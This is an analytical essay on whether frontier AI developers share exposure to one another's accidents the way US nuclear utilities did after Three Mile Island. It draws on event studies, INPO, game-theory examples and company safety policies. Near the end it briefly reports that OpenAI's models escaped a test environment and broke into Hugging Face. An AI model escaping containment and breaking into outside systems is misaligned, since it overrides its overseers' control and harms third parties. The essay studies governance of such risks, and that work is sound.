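# Whether frontier AI developers are mutual hostages like nuclear operators

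## What made nuclear operators hostages of each other

Firms are mutual hostages when a serious accident at any one of them heavily damages all the others. The description comes from the American nuclear power industry. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the companies that ran the country's other reactors concluded that another such accident at any plant could ruin them all. Later that year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body through which they inspect and rate one another's plants.

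The same question arises about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole AI industry's reputation, and that this creates a collective action problem because each firm pays for its own precautions while all firms share the reputation those precautions protect.

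If a disaster at one AI developer would hurt the others, each has a selfish reason to check on the others and to help pay for a body that does so, even where no law requires it. If rivals would instead gain from the disaster, that reason disappears, and safety depends on law or on each firm's fear of its own accidents. There are roughly three views: that developers are already mutual hostages, that they are rivals first, and that they are exposed to each other's accidents only where the law makes them so.

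### The accident and its owner

Around four in the morning on March 28, 1979, a minor piece of equipment failed in the second unit at Three Mile Island. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. As Walker (2004) recounts in *Three Mile Island*, nothing in the control room showed clearly whether the valve was open or how much water covered the reactor core. The operators worried that one part of the system held too much water, when the core had too little, and they overrode safety systems that could have limited the damage. About half the core melted, though engineers established this only years later. The containment building held, and of some 64 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the core, fewer than 20 reached the open air. More than 100,000 residents still fled, according to the Engineering and Technology History Wiki's *Panic at Three Mile Island*. Most later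 studies found little or no effect on public health, although one team disputed this.

The accident was a financial calamity for the plant's owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), which cut its dividend and told shareholders in May 1979 that it faced bankruptcy without government help. Linke and Zumwalt (1980), in *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital*, estimated that its share price fell by about half. The cleanup lasted until 1990 and cost about $1 billion. GPU's shareholders, customers and insurers paid roughly two-thirds of that, and other American electricity companies paid part of the rest. The damaged unit never ran again, and its undamaged twin, which was down for refuelling on the day of the accident, stood idle until October 1985. The fine from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, was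 $155,000, a record at the time but trivial next to these sums.

### What it cost the other utilities

Economists usually measure this kind of damage with an event study. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the stock market as a whole:

R = α + βRₘ + ε

Here R is the share's return over a day or a week, Rₘ is the market's return, β is the share's sensitivity to the market, α is a constant and ε is the unexplained remainder. After the event, researchers subtract the return predicted by the equation from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return, and its running total (the cumulative abnormal return) is an estimate of what the event cost shareholders.

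Bowen, Castanias and Daley applied the method to 83 electric utilities in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1983). Aktar (2005) summarises their results in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island*. Five weeks after the accident, the average utility had lost 4 percent of its share value. Utilities with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear plants had lost 6.6 percent, and those with reactors from Babcock and Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor, had lost 6.9 percent. The small gap between the last two figures suggests that investors feared for nuclear power in general more than for one maker's design.

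In 1983, Hill and Schneeweis compared 34 nuclear utilities with 30 others. Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012) report in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy* that the nuclear group suffered statistically significant losses in the month of the Three Mile Island accident and the month after, while the non-nuclear group's losses were not significant. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb found in 1986 that lenders demanded a higher risk premium from every electric utility after the accident, and a much higher one from those with reactors. This mattered more to nuclear utilities than to most firms because a reactor costs far more to build than a coal plant, so its owner has to borrow more.

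Some researchers dispute these findings. Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, followed 17 utilities that operated their own reactors and 28 with no nuclear investment for sixty weeks before and after the accident. GPU's cumulative abnormal return fell to −121.6 percent after a year (a sum of weekly percentages can fall below −100), while the returns of the other two groups fluctuated around zero. Their second test allowed β to change after the accident and corrected for correlation between one week's return and the next. It found no significant abnormal loss for GPU or either group. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* raises the same methodological objection directly against Bowen, Castanias and Daley.

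The objection is weaker than it first seems. The second test found no significant loss even at GPU, whose shares had halved and which was warning of bankruptcy, so it could hardly have detected a loss of 6 or 7 percent elsewhere. The long window has a similar weakness. By Chen and colleagues' figures, the part of the nuclear group's weekly return that the market did not explain had a standard deviation of about 2 percent after the accident. Over sixty weeks, chance alone would then move the total by about 15 percentage points, enough to hide a single loss of the size that Bowen, Castanias and Daley measured.

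Linke and Zumwalt's earlier paper partly reconciles the two sides. Shares in nuclear utilities dropped quickly after the accident while shares in other utilities did not, but the two groups were moving together again after six to eight weeks. The nuclear utilities probably did lose several percent, though perhaps only briefly, and far less than the plant's owner lost. Share prices alone are therefore weak support for calling the operators hostages of each other.

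The heavier damage came through regulation and took years. The NRC stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences while it worked out what to change. President Carter supported the pause but asked the agency to end it within six months. Utilities expected to complete thirty-eight new plants by the end of 1982, and none could earn money without an operating licence. The NRC then issued new rules on control-room instruments, hydrogen, radiation monitoring and the licensing of senior operators. From August 1980 it refused new operating licences to plants without a satisfactory emergency plan, and it required owners of running plants to draw up adequate procedures too.

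These rules applied to good and bad operators alike. Walker writes that they added significantly to the cost of plants under construction and in service, and utility executives at the time speculated that the cost could reach billions of dollars. Investors seem to have expected these costs. The thesis *Investigation into the risk perceptions of investors* found that perceived risk rose most for utilities that already operated reactors, but it also rose for those that had only committed money to future ones. Although the latter had no reactors that could have an accident, they could still face a harder licensing process.

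Orders for new reactors had collapsed well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities ordered a record 44 in 1973. Then the oil embargo pushed up fuel prices and inflation, borrowing became more expensive, and electricity demand fell short of forecasts. By late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of their 191 nuclear projects and cancelled nine, and from 1975 through 1978 they ordered only 11 reactors. A year before the accident, *Business Week* wrote that the industry might collapse within a decade.

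After the Three Mile Island accident, Walker writes, new orders became inconceivable, and by early 1985 utilities had cancelled twenty-eight plants, some of them nearly finished. But high interest rates, weak demand, cost overruns and shoddy construction contributed to those cancellations, and nobody can say how many of the plants would have gone ahead without the accident. The licensing pause, the new rules and the cost of meeting them can safely be attributed to it. The loss of orders was mostly due to other causes, though the accident may well have removed any chance of a recovery.

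A significant share of Americans also went from ambivalence about building more reactors to opposing it. In May 1986, after the far worse accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, a poll by ABC News and the *Washington Post* found 78 percent against new plants, but a majority, 54 percent to 41, also opposed closing the plants already running. The other operators therefore lost most of their prospects for growth but kept their existing business.

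### Rees's thesis and the work of INPO

Within two weeks of the accident, utility executives had formed a committee to coordinate their response. According to Walker, they reasoned that a badly run plant threatened the reputation and finances of every other plant, including those with excellent records. They also wanted to keep the government out of their management. The two motives are hard to separate, because intrusive regulation was one of the main ways one company's failure would affect the others.

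In *Hostages of each other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees (1994) argues that the accident transformed the safety standards, operations and management of American nuclear plants, and that self-regulation accounts for a surprising amount of the change. He calls the method communitarian regulation. An industry agrees on what responsible conduct looks like, and its members hold one another to it because each stands to suffer from another's lapse. The change he describes was largely in people and habits. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* cites his grouping of the recommendations from the official inquiry into the accident into four categories: management involvement, systems of norms, learning from experience, and professionalism.

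INPO is central to that argument. It opened in January 1980 with $11 million a year from the utilities and plans for a professional staff of two hundred. It sets standards for running a plant, inspects and rates each plant, accredits training programmes for operators and shares what each plant learns with the others. It cannot fine anyone or revoke a licence. It works mainly by making chief executives uncomfortable when their plants compare badly with those of their peers, which one scholar quoted by Walker called "management by embarrassment". Membership is voluntary. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, though several reactor start-ups have so far stayed out. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

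It is fair to ask Rees how much of this comes from peer pressure and how much from the NRC's presence in the background. The best-known case points to both. In 1987 it came out that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut the plant for two years. INPO pressed the company's board to replace its top executives, and the board did so. It is remarkable that a private body brought down the management of a member firm, but the government had already closed that firm's reactor.

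The utilities were as exposed to one another in 1977 as they were during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but they built nothing like INPO until that accident made the exposure clear. In 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock and Wilcox reactor, went through a very similar chain of events, but an operator closed a valve in time. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC effectively warned other owners.

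### Net spillover, and the conditions behind the nuclear case

To put the question to another industry one has to separate two effects that an accident has on the firms that did not cause it. Contagion is the loss it brings them, through public opinion, regulation, lawsuits, insurance or the cost of capital. Gain to rivals is what they pick up from the stricken firm: customers, staff, investment. The difference is the net spillover:

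net spillover = contagion − gain to rivals

Firms are mutual hostages only if an accident at one clearly does the others more harm than good. A fall in an uninvolved company's share price is a rough estimate of that net harm, since investors have already weighed the harm they expect against any business the company might win.

A firm has a selfish reason to pay for policing its rivals only if their accidents would hurt it on balance. Suppose a nuclear utility worth $1 billion would lose 6.6 percent of its value, or $66 million, if another utility had an accident like the one in 1979. A shared inspectorate that cut the yearly chance of such an accident by one percentage point would be worth $660,000 a year to that utility. INPO's first budget, divided evenly among the 34 nuclear utilities that Hill and Schneeweis studied, comes to about $320,000 each. The company's value and the one-point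 reduction are invented, but the example suggests that even a modest net loss from others' accidents can justify the dues. A firm that would gain on balance from its rivals' accidents would make itself worse off by paying to prevent them.

When the figure is positive, each firm is also tempted to free-ride by spending less on safety and relying on the reputation that other firms' care has earned for the industry. The inspections and ratings exist to counter this temptation.

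In the nuclear case, the net spillover was positive largely because rivals gained close to nothing. Each utility served its own territory at prices set by a state commission, so a household near Harrisburg that had lost faith in GPU could not switch to a utility in Ohio. At most, a neighbouring utility could hope to sell replacement power. Aktar tested whether utilities with spare capacity did better than the rest after Chernobyl and found no significant effect. Price regulation also meant that a utility could ask its commission to let it recover the cost of safety work from customers, though commissions did not always agree, and that it lost no market share by teaching another utility how to run a reactor well. The companies that do gain from nuclear accidents are outside the industry. Ferstl and colleagues note that on the first trading day after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, a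 global index of nuclear companies fell 7.7 percent and an index of clean-energy companies rose 4.6 percent.

Contagion was strong because the utilities were similar and answered to the same authority. Nearly all American reactors were water-cooled, so a fault at one raised doubts about the others, and lessons from one were useful at the others. All the operators were domestic companies with federal licences, so a single club could include every firm whose accident on American soil might hurt the rest. The NRC could shut any of them down, and had ordered five operating plants to close for a safety review only two weeks before Three Mile Island. Federal law also pooled part of the industry's liability for an accident.

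Two later accidents give some idea of which of these mattered most. The Chernobyl reactor was foreign and its design was quite unlike American ones, but Aktar found that 99 American utilities lost an average of 2.1 percent of their share value over the first three trading days. The loss was insignificant for utilities with no nuclear capacity, 2.6 percent for those that relied on it most, and 5.6 percent for those already in difficulty with the NRC or state commissions over their nuclear plants. The Fukushima reactors were of an American design still in use in the United States, yet Ferstl and colleagues could not confirm any abnormal loss for American nuclear companies. They did find significant losses in France, in Japan, and in Germany, whose government announced within three days that it would reconsider nuclear power.

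These results fit better with the idea that an accident damages other firms through the regulators and politicians who oversee them, and that the damage is worst where a firm needs their permission for something. If the damage depended on technical similarity, the results should be the other way round. But two accidents are thin evidence for a general rule, and Camacho writes that Fukushima halted a hoped-for revival of reactor building in the United States, a loss that the share prices of existing operators might not show.

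The same questions apply to frontier AI developers: whether customers can switch from one firm to another, whether the products are similar enough for one failure to discredit the rest, whether a shared body can reach every firm that could cause the accident, and whether any authority can stop them all at once.

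## The case that one accident would damage every AI developer

Those who think frontier developers are already mutual hostages argue mainly from reputation. Customers find it easier to judge an industry, or a well-known firm, than to judge one particular product, so each firm's business depends partly on how its rivals behave. Trout makes this argument at length but does not think it matters much for everyday failures. Consumers can look up how often a chatbot makes things up, and reviewers write plenty about faulty code. Businesses have a harder time, because AI systems are complex, change quickly and learn from data that outsiders cannot inspect. But developers can reassure business customers by promising to cover some of their legal costs, and several insurers now sell cover for small and medium-sized AI failures. (One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, employs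 Trout.)

Trout argues that in a rare catastrophe, "the carelessness of one AI developer could devastate the entire industry". At worst, the industry would collapse into a new "AI winter", a long period in which investment and interest fall sharply, and consumers would miss out on much of AI's potential benefit for a generation. No such accident had happened when Trout wrote this in December 2025, so the argument relied on the nuclear precedent. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima strengthened anti-nuclear movements even in countries where they had not occurred, such as Germany and Switzerland.

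*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives figures for the same precedent. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed it. Three Mile Island was associated with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and after Chernobyl countries were over 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants than before. CNAS concludes that one large AI disaster, in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology, could destroy public trust and stall innovation.

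The construction figures probably overstate the accidents' effect, because American orders had collapsed well before Three Mile Island. CNAS also worries less about firms than about the United States falling behind its foreign competitors, which implies that developers elsewhere would carry on and perhaps benefit. On that account, an American accident would harm only American developers.

### What the developers expect

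Regulators and politicians did the most harm to the nuclear utilities, and AI executives seem to expect the same. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately planning for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI replied that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

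The planners assumed that Democrats would come out of the November midterm elections stronger and move fast to shut AI down. Some Democratic proposals would ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pause advanced development. A bill to require a kill switch on advanced AI had support from both parties and some in the industry. A ban or a pause would stop careful developers along with the one that caused the accident, much as the NRC's licensing pause held up every utility with an unfinished plant in 1979. This is probably the best reason to expect contagion in AI, and it applies even if customers can tell developers apart.

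It may also be hard to blame a single company. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial firms in which a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Claude Code, an Anthropic product, for help finding places to sell it. Politicians could blame any of several developers for a larger crime of this kind.

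Still, a company that feared only its own accident would run much the same exercises. The planners also saw obstacles to any shutdown, because the economy now depends on building data centres and anyone can already download many models capable of causing harm. If they are right, the political damage to uninvolved developers might be smaller than the word "revolt" suggests.

According to Curi, AI developers are responding to the danger mainly by racing to educate members of Congress, because they want to shape the laws that follow a first catastrophe. The nuclear utilities also wanted to limit government intrusion, but they inspected one another's plants as part of that effort. Curi describes no similar plan among AI developers.

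When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could hurt its business even if its own models did no harm, as Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). It expected the harm to come through damage to the industry's reputation, a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

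Companies that sell shares have good legal reasons to list every conceivable risk, and Anthropic's list took up 93 of 335 pages. The warning is therefore better evidence that the company thinks contagion is possible than that it thinks contagion is likely. A list of risks also leaves out offsetting gains, such as the customers Anthropic might win after a rival's accident. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its attention to safety, so it could conceivably win quite a few.

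### Two meanings of "hostage"

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article published on the website Live Science in October 2026, Bhardwaj applies Rees's phrase directly to AI, writing that the largest AI firms "increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another". Bhardwaj's first reason is that if one firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards, others may take it as permission to do the same. Bhardwaj then turns to a different worry, that an incident could shut down an electricity grid or cause mass misdiagnosis in a health system, and that the companies will lose credibility and face legal consequences unless they regulate themselves first.

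A firm can be a hostage in two ways. A rival's accident would damage it, and a rival's recklessness can force it to either be reckless too or lose the race, even if no accident ever occurs. Herbst's newsletter essay *The Clause That Can't Fire* (2026) is about the race. In Herbst's account, the developers keep going because they are afraid of each other, and each chief executive distrusts the rest and believes himself to be "the safe pair of hands".

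Only shared damage gives a firm a selfish reason to prevent its rival's accident. A firm that has to keep up with a reckless rival wants that rival to slow down, and an accident might well do that. Such a firm could welcome a truce that limited everyone's pace, and might even want inspectors to enforce it. But without shared damage, it would have no selfish reason to warn the rival of a flaw or teach it a better safety technique, which is much of what INPO does for its members.

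The nuclear utilities were hostages almost entirely because an accident at one would damage them all. They served separate territories, so none had to run its reactors carelessly to keep up with a careless utility in another state. Bhardwaj's opening sentences therefore describe a problem that INPO never had to solve, and the nuclear model addresses only the worry about credibility and legal consequences. Frontier developers could face both shared damage and competitive pressure. Fear of a shared disaster would then push them to police one another, while the race pushed each to spend less on safety.

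### Why hostages still cut corners

Even without a race, firms that share the damage from accidents can spend too little on preventing them. Suppose an accident at any one of four developers costs that firm 100 and each of its three rivals 40, net of any business the rivals gain. A safeguard costs 1.5 and lowers the adopting firm's chance of an accident by one percentage point.

The firm's own expected saving is one percent of 100, or 1.0. That is less than the 1.5 it would have to pay, so it declines. But the safeguard also saves each rival one percent of 40, or 0.4, and the four firms together save

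0.01 × (100 + 3 × 40) = 2.2

which is more than the cost. The industry as a whole would be better off with the safeguard, though no firm would buy it alone.

If all four firms face the same choice, each one's result depends on how many of its rivals adopt the safeguard:

| Rivals that adopt it | Firm adopts it too | Firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
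| 3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Each firm is 0.5 better off if it skips the safeguard, whatever the others do. If they all skip it, each ends up with nothing instead of 0.7. Trout expects this free-riding among AI developers. A careless firm keeps what it saves on safety and passes most of the resulting risk to its competitors.

The rivals can help to pay for one firm's safeguard. If each of the three gives 0.2, the firm that adopts it pays only 0.9 for a saving of 1.0, and each rival spends 0.2 to save 0.4. No rival would do this alone, since it would have to put in at least 0.5 to save 0.4, but two could profitably do it without the third. Each rival is therefore tempted to let the other two pay, which recreates the original problem on a smaller scale. Alternatively, all four firms can agree to adopt the safeguard and check that everyone has. Each firm gains 0.7 if all four comply, so it should be willing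 to pay up to that amount for inspections that ensure they do.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that an accident costs each rival 40. If it cost each rival less than about 17, the safeguard would not be worth its price even to the four firms together. The number of firms also matters. After Three Mile Island, a typical nuclear utility's shares fell only about a seventh as far as those of the plant's owner, but there were more than thirty such utilities. If all the companies had been the same size, the utilities' combined losses would have been more than four times the owner's. There are only a few frontier developers, so each would have to lose a larger share of its value for the collective case to be as strong. But a few firms can reach an agreement and monitor each other more easily than thirty can.

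Some evidence suggests that firms can sustain bargains like this. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in the University of Oxford policy paper *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, concluded that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. They used lessons from both industries to make recommendations for consortia and national regulators. The consortia they had in mind included the Frontier Model Forum, through which several frontier developers share safety information.

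Aviation is a more encouraging comparison for AI than nuclear power, because airlines, like AI developers and unlike nuclear utilities, compete for the same customers. But both airlines and utilities had powerful regulators, so the record that Simpson and colleagues describe is better evidence about whether firms can cooperate on safety than about whether shared exposure alone would make them do it. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum as a possible beginning of an INPO for AI, but one with "a very long way to go". Competitors struggle to trust each other and to make believable promises, have to comply with antitrust law, and disagree about what the dangers are. Trout doubts that they will overcome these obstacles without help and proposes compulsory insurance to bring them together.

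Neither the owner's 1.0 nor the industry's 2.2 includes harm to the public. Suppose the accident also did 1,000 of damage to people outside the industry, and no firm had to pay for it. Lowering its chance by one percentage point would then be worth another 10 to the public. A safeguard that cost 5 would be worth much more than that to society, but the four developers would turn it down even if they cooperated perfectly, because it would save them only 2.2 in total. Mutual hostages therefore have a reason to protect the public only as far as doing so reduces the industry's own losses.

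Their interest in a common reputation can even work against the public. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Trout, citing a 1983 newspaper commentary, writes that the two sides abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. The motive that Trout attributes to mutual hostages led those owners to keep the facts quiet. But Trout also writes that, in at least one case, INPO leaked damaging information about a plant owner to the NRC and so brought about the dismissal of two of the company's top executives. Shared exposure gives firms a reason to prevent accidents but also a reason to hide them, and which reason is stronger may depend largely on whether a regulator is there to receive the information.

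### When the most optimistic developer decides

Trout's second problem would remain even if every developer cared only about the good of humanity. It comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Suppose several well-meaning people can each take a step on their own that is in fact harmful, and each has to estimate its value from imperfect evidence. The step goes ahead if just one of them badly overestimates its value, which becomes more likely as the number of people grows. An example from the paper is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits but had not.

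In the model, the step has a true value V, and each agent's estimate is V plus a random error. F is the cumulative distribution function of the error, so F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. When V is negative, an agent correctly holds back if its error is no larger than −V. The chance that at least one of N agents wrongly goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, a single developer would release a harmful model about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one developer releases it is about 50 percent with four developers and about 82 percent with ten. This happens even though none of them is selfish or biased towards optimism, because the highest estimate determines whether the model is released, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high.

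The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but AI developers read the same research and use similar methods, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes would make a lone misjudgement less likely than the formula predicts, but they would also make the other developers less likely to notice when one of them is wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should act less readily than their own judgement would justify. One way is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. Another is for each agent to judge the step's value on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest, since its decision makes a difference only in that case. In a version of the model where harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, each of two agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. Giving every developer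 a veto would be a poor solution, because the most pessimistic one would decide and the group would block too many worthwhile steps.

This gives developers a reason to check one another's work that does not depend on the net spillover. A firm that cared about the common good would want to stop a rival's mistaken release even if it stood to gain customers from the disaster. The remedy also differs from the one for free-riding. Dues and inspections can help with a free-rider, which knows that a safeguard is worth having but leaves the cost to others. A firm that has misjudged its own model needs to see other people's evidence and take it seriously.

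Trout's example is a startup founder who does not mind losing money, believes that aligning superhuman AI with human values is a solved problem, and dismisses warnings from the few outsiders who can see what the company is doing. Sharing evidence would do little to stop such a founder. Rivals would need either the power to block the release themselves or a regulator willing to block it.

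## The case that AI developers are rivals first

AI developers can take each other's customers, which American nuclear utilities could not do in 1979. A business that builds a product on an AI model usually reaches the model over the internet, and it can often switch to a competing one by changing a line of code. Someone who uses a chatbot at home only has to download a different app. After a serious accident at one developer, many of its customers would probably move to its rivals instead of giving up AI. If the rivals gained more from that business than they lost through contagion, the accident would benefit them overall.

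Some people seem to choose between developers on principle. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic rose quickly to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the days after it refused demands from the Pentagon. But no rival had just had an accident, and downloads are worth much less than contracts with large businesses, which are slower to switch. A rival also needs spare computing power before it can serve many new customers at once.

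Staff can move as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the thousands of people offered jobs at Anthropic, which he runs, joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He is not a neutral source, but he is describing a firm that wins staff from its rivals by looking safer, and an accident at a rival would presumably help it win more.

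### What a rival's accident is worth

In the earlier example of four developers, a safeguard cost 1.5 and lowered the adopting firm's chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident cost that firm 100 and each rival 40. Suppose instead that contagion costs each rival only 10, while the customers it picks up from the stricken firm are worth 20. Each rival now gains 10 on balance, and the safeguard saves the four firms together

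0.01 × (100 − 3 × 10) = 0.7

This is less than the 1.5 it costs, so the industry is better off without the safeguard. Each rival would lose an expected 0.1 if the firm adopted it, and therefore has no reason to help pay for it or press for inspections.

Competition does give each developer a stronger reason to avoid accidents of its own. In this example, the firm that has the accident loses 100, of which 60 is business that goes to its rivals. If its customers could not leave, it would lose only 40 and would pay at most 0.4 for the safeguard instead of 1.0. So a developer could take great care with its own models and have no interest in the safety of anyone else's. If it found a flaw in a competitor's model, it might even prefer to tell the press rather than the competitor.

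The argument works best for accidents of moderate size. Rivals can gain at most the stricken firm's customers, staff and investors, but they could lose nearly everything if an accident led to a ban on advanced AI. Those who call developers mutual hostages are mostly thinking of accidents that could lead to such a ban. A developer could therefore gain from most of its rivals' accidents and still be ruined by the worst one. If so, it would have a reason to help prevent only the worst.

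### The race to be first

Developers might behave as rivals even if a disaster would hurt them all equally. Being first to build a much more capable AI could be worth far more than being second, especially if that AI helps build its successor and the leader pulls further ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

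Suppose that four equally matched developers compete for a prize of 1,000, and that a firm which cuts corners on safety is twice as likely to win as one which does not. Each firm that cuts corners adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that costs every firm 400. Cutting corners therefore costs the firm that does it an expected 40. What it gains depends on how many of its rivals do the same:

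| Rivals that cut corners | Firm's chance of winning if careful | Its chance if it cuts corners | Expected gain from cutting corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 40% | 150 |
| 1 | 20% | 33% | 133 |
| 2 | 17% | 29% | 119 |
| 3 | 14% | 25% | 107 |

The gain always exceeds 40, so every firm cuts corners. Each still has a 25 percent chance of winning, but the chance of a disaster has risen by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of 160 for each firm. The firms race even though they are perfect hostages of each other. Caution would be the better choice whatever the others did only if each firm stood to lose more than 1,500 in a disaster, one and a half times the prize.

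An agreement to be careful would save each of the four firms 160, so all of them should want one. But a firm that secretly broke it while the others complied would come out 110 ahead, so the agreement would need inspectors good enough to catch cheating.

The conclusion depends on how much more winning is worth than losing. If the difference were only 200, a firm could gain at most 30 by cutting corners and would not do so. Nobody knows how much more first place in AI is worth than second, or how much safety work slows a developer down.

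Many people inside the companies believe they are in a race of this kind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement saying that no developer can risk slowing down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race between it and OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The American government adds to the pressure, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejects a pause, arguing that Chinese developers would not join it.

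Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, thinks the companies created this race themselves. Atlas Daily quotes him as saying the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Two leading developers have safety policies that allow for what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. In a section on marginal risk, OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change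 publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the total risk once someone else has released a dangerous system. This argument is fair for dangers that either model could cause, such as helping someone make a weapon. It is much weaker for a model that might cause harm by itself, because a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger from the first.

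The requirement to stay more careful than the other developer limits how far OpenAI can lower its safety standard, but the limit depends on the least careful firm. If every developer had the same clause and used it fully, each could lower its standard to just above that firm's.

OpenAI may soon change these terms. It said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That September, it still used the framework's thresholds to classify GPT-6 Astra as its first model with Critical capabilities in cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

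Anthropic made a larger change in 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which plays the same role as OpenAI's framework, originally required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that version 3.0 dropped the explicit references to pausing. The company now says it will put safeguards in place, publish safety evaluations and explain how it handles risks.

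Anthropic gave competition as its reason. In a passage quoted by Futurism, it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy now contains "no commitments, only statements of intent", and that people can only choose whether to trust the company's leaders.

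Neither text proves that the company that published it will lower its safeguards. But both companies expect a rival to be careless, and both want to be free to change their own practices in response. INPO's members instead press a careless utility to improve. That works because the other utilities lose nothing to the careless one while the pressure takes effect, whereas an AI developer could lose the race.

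### The attempt to slow down together

Alaga and Schuett proposed a way out of this rivalry in *Coordinated pausing*, before the companies took up the idea. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model failed. In 2026 several companies came closer to doing this than they ever had.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This accident prompted more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies to publish a statement a week later called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

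The signatories say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and ask the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House.

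In September, Amodei went further and proposed a three-step plan. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check whether the company was keeping its safety promises. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

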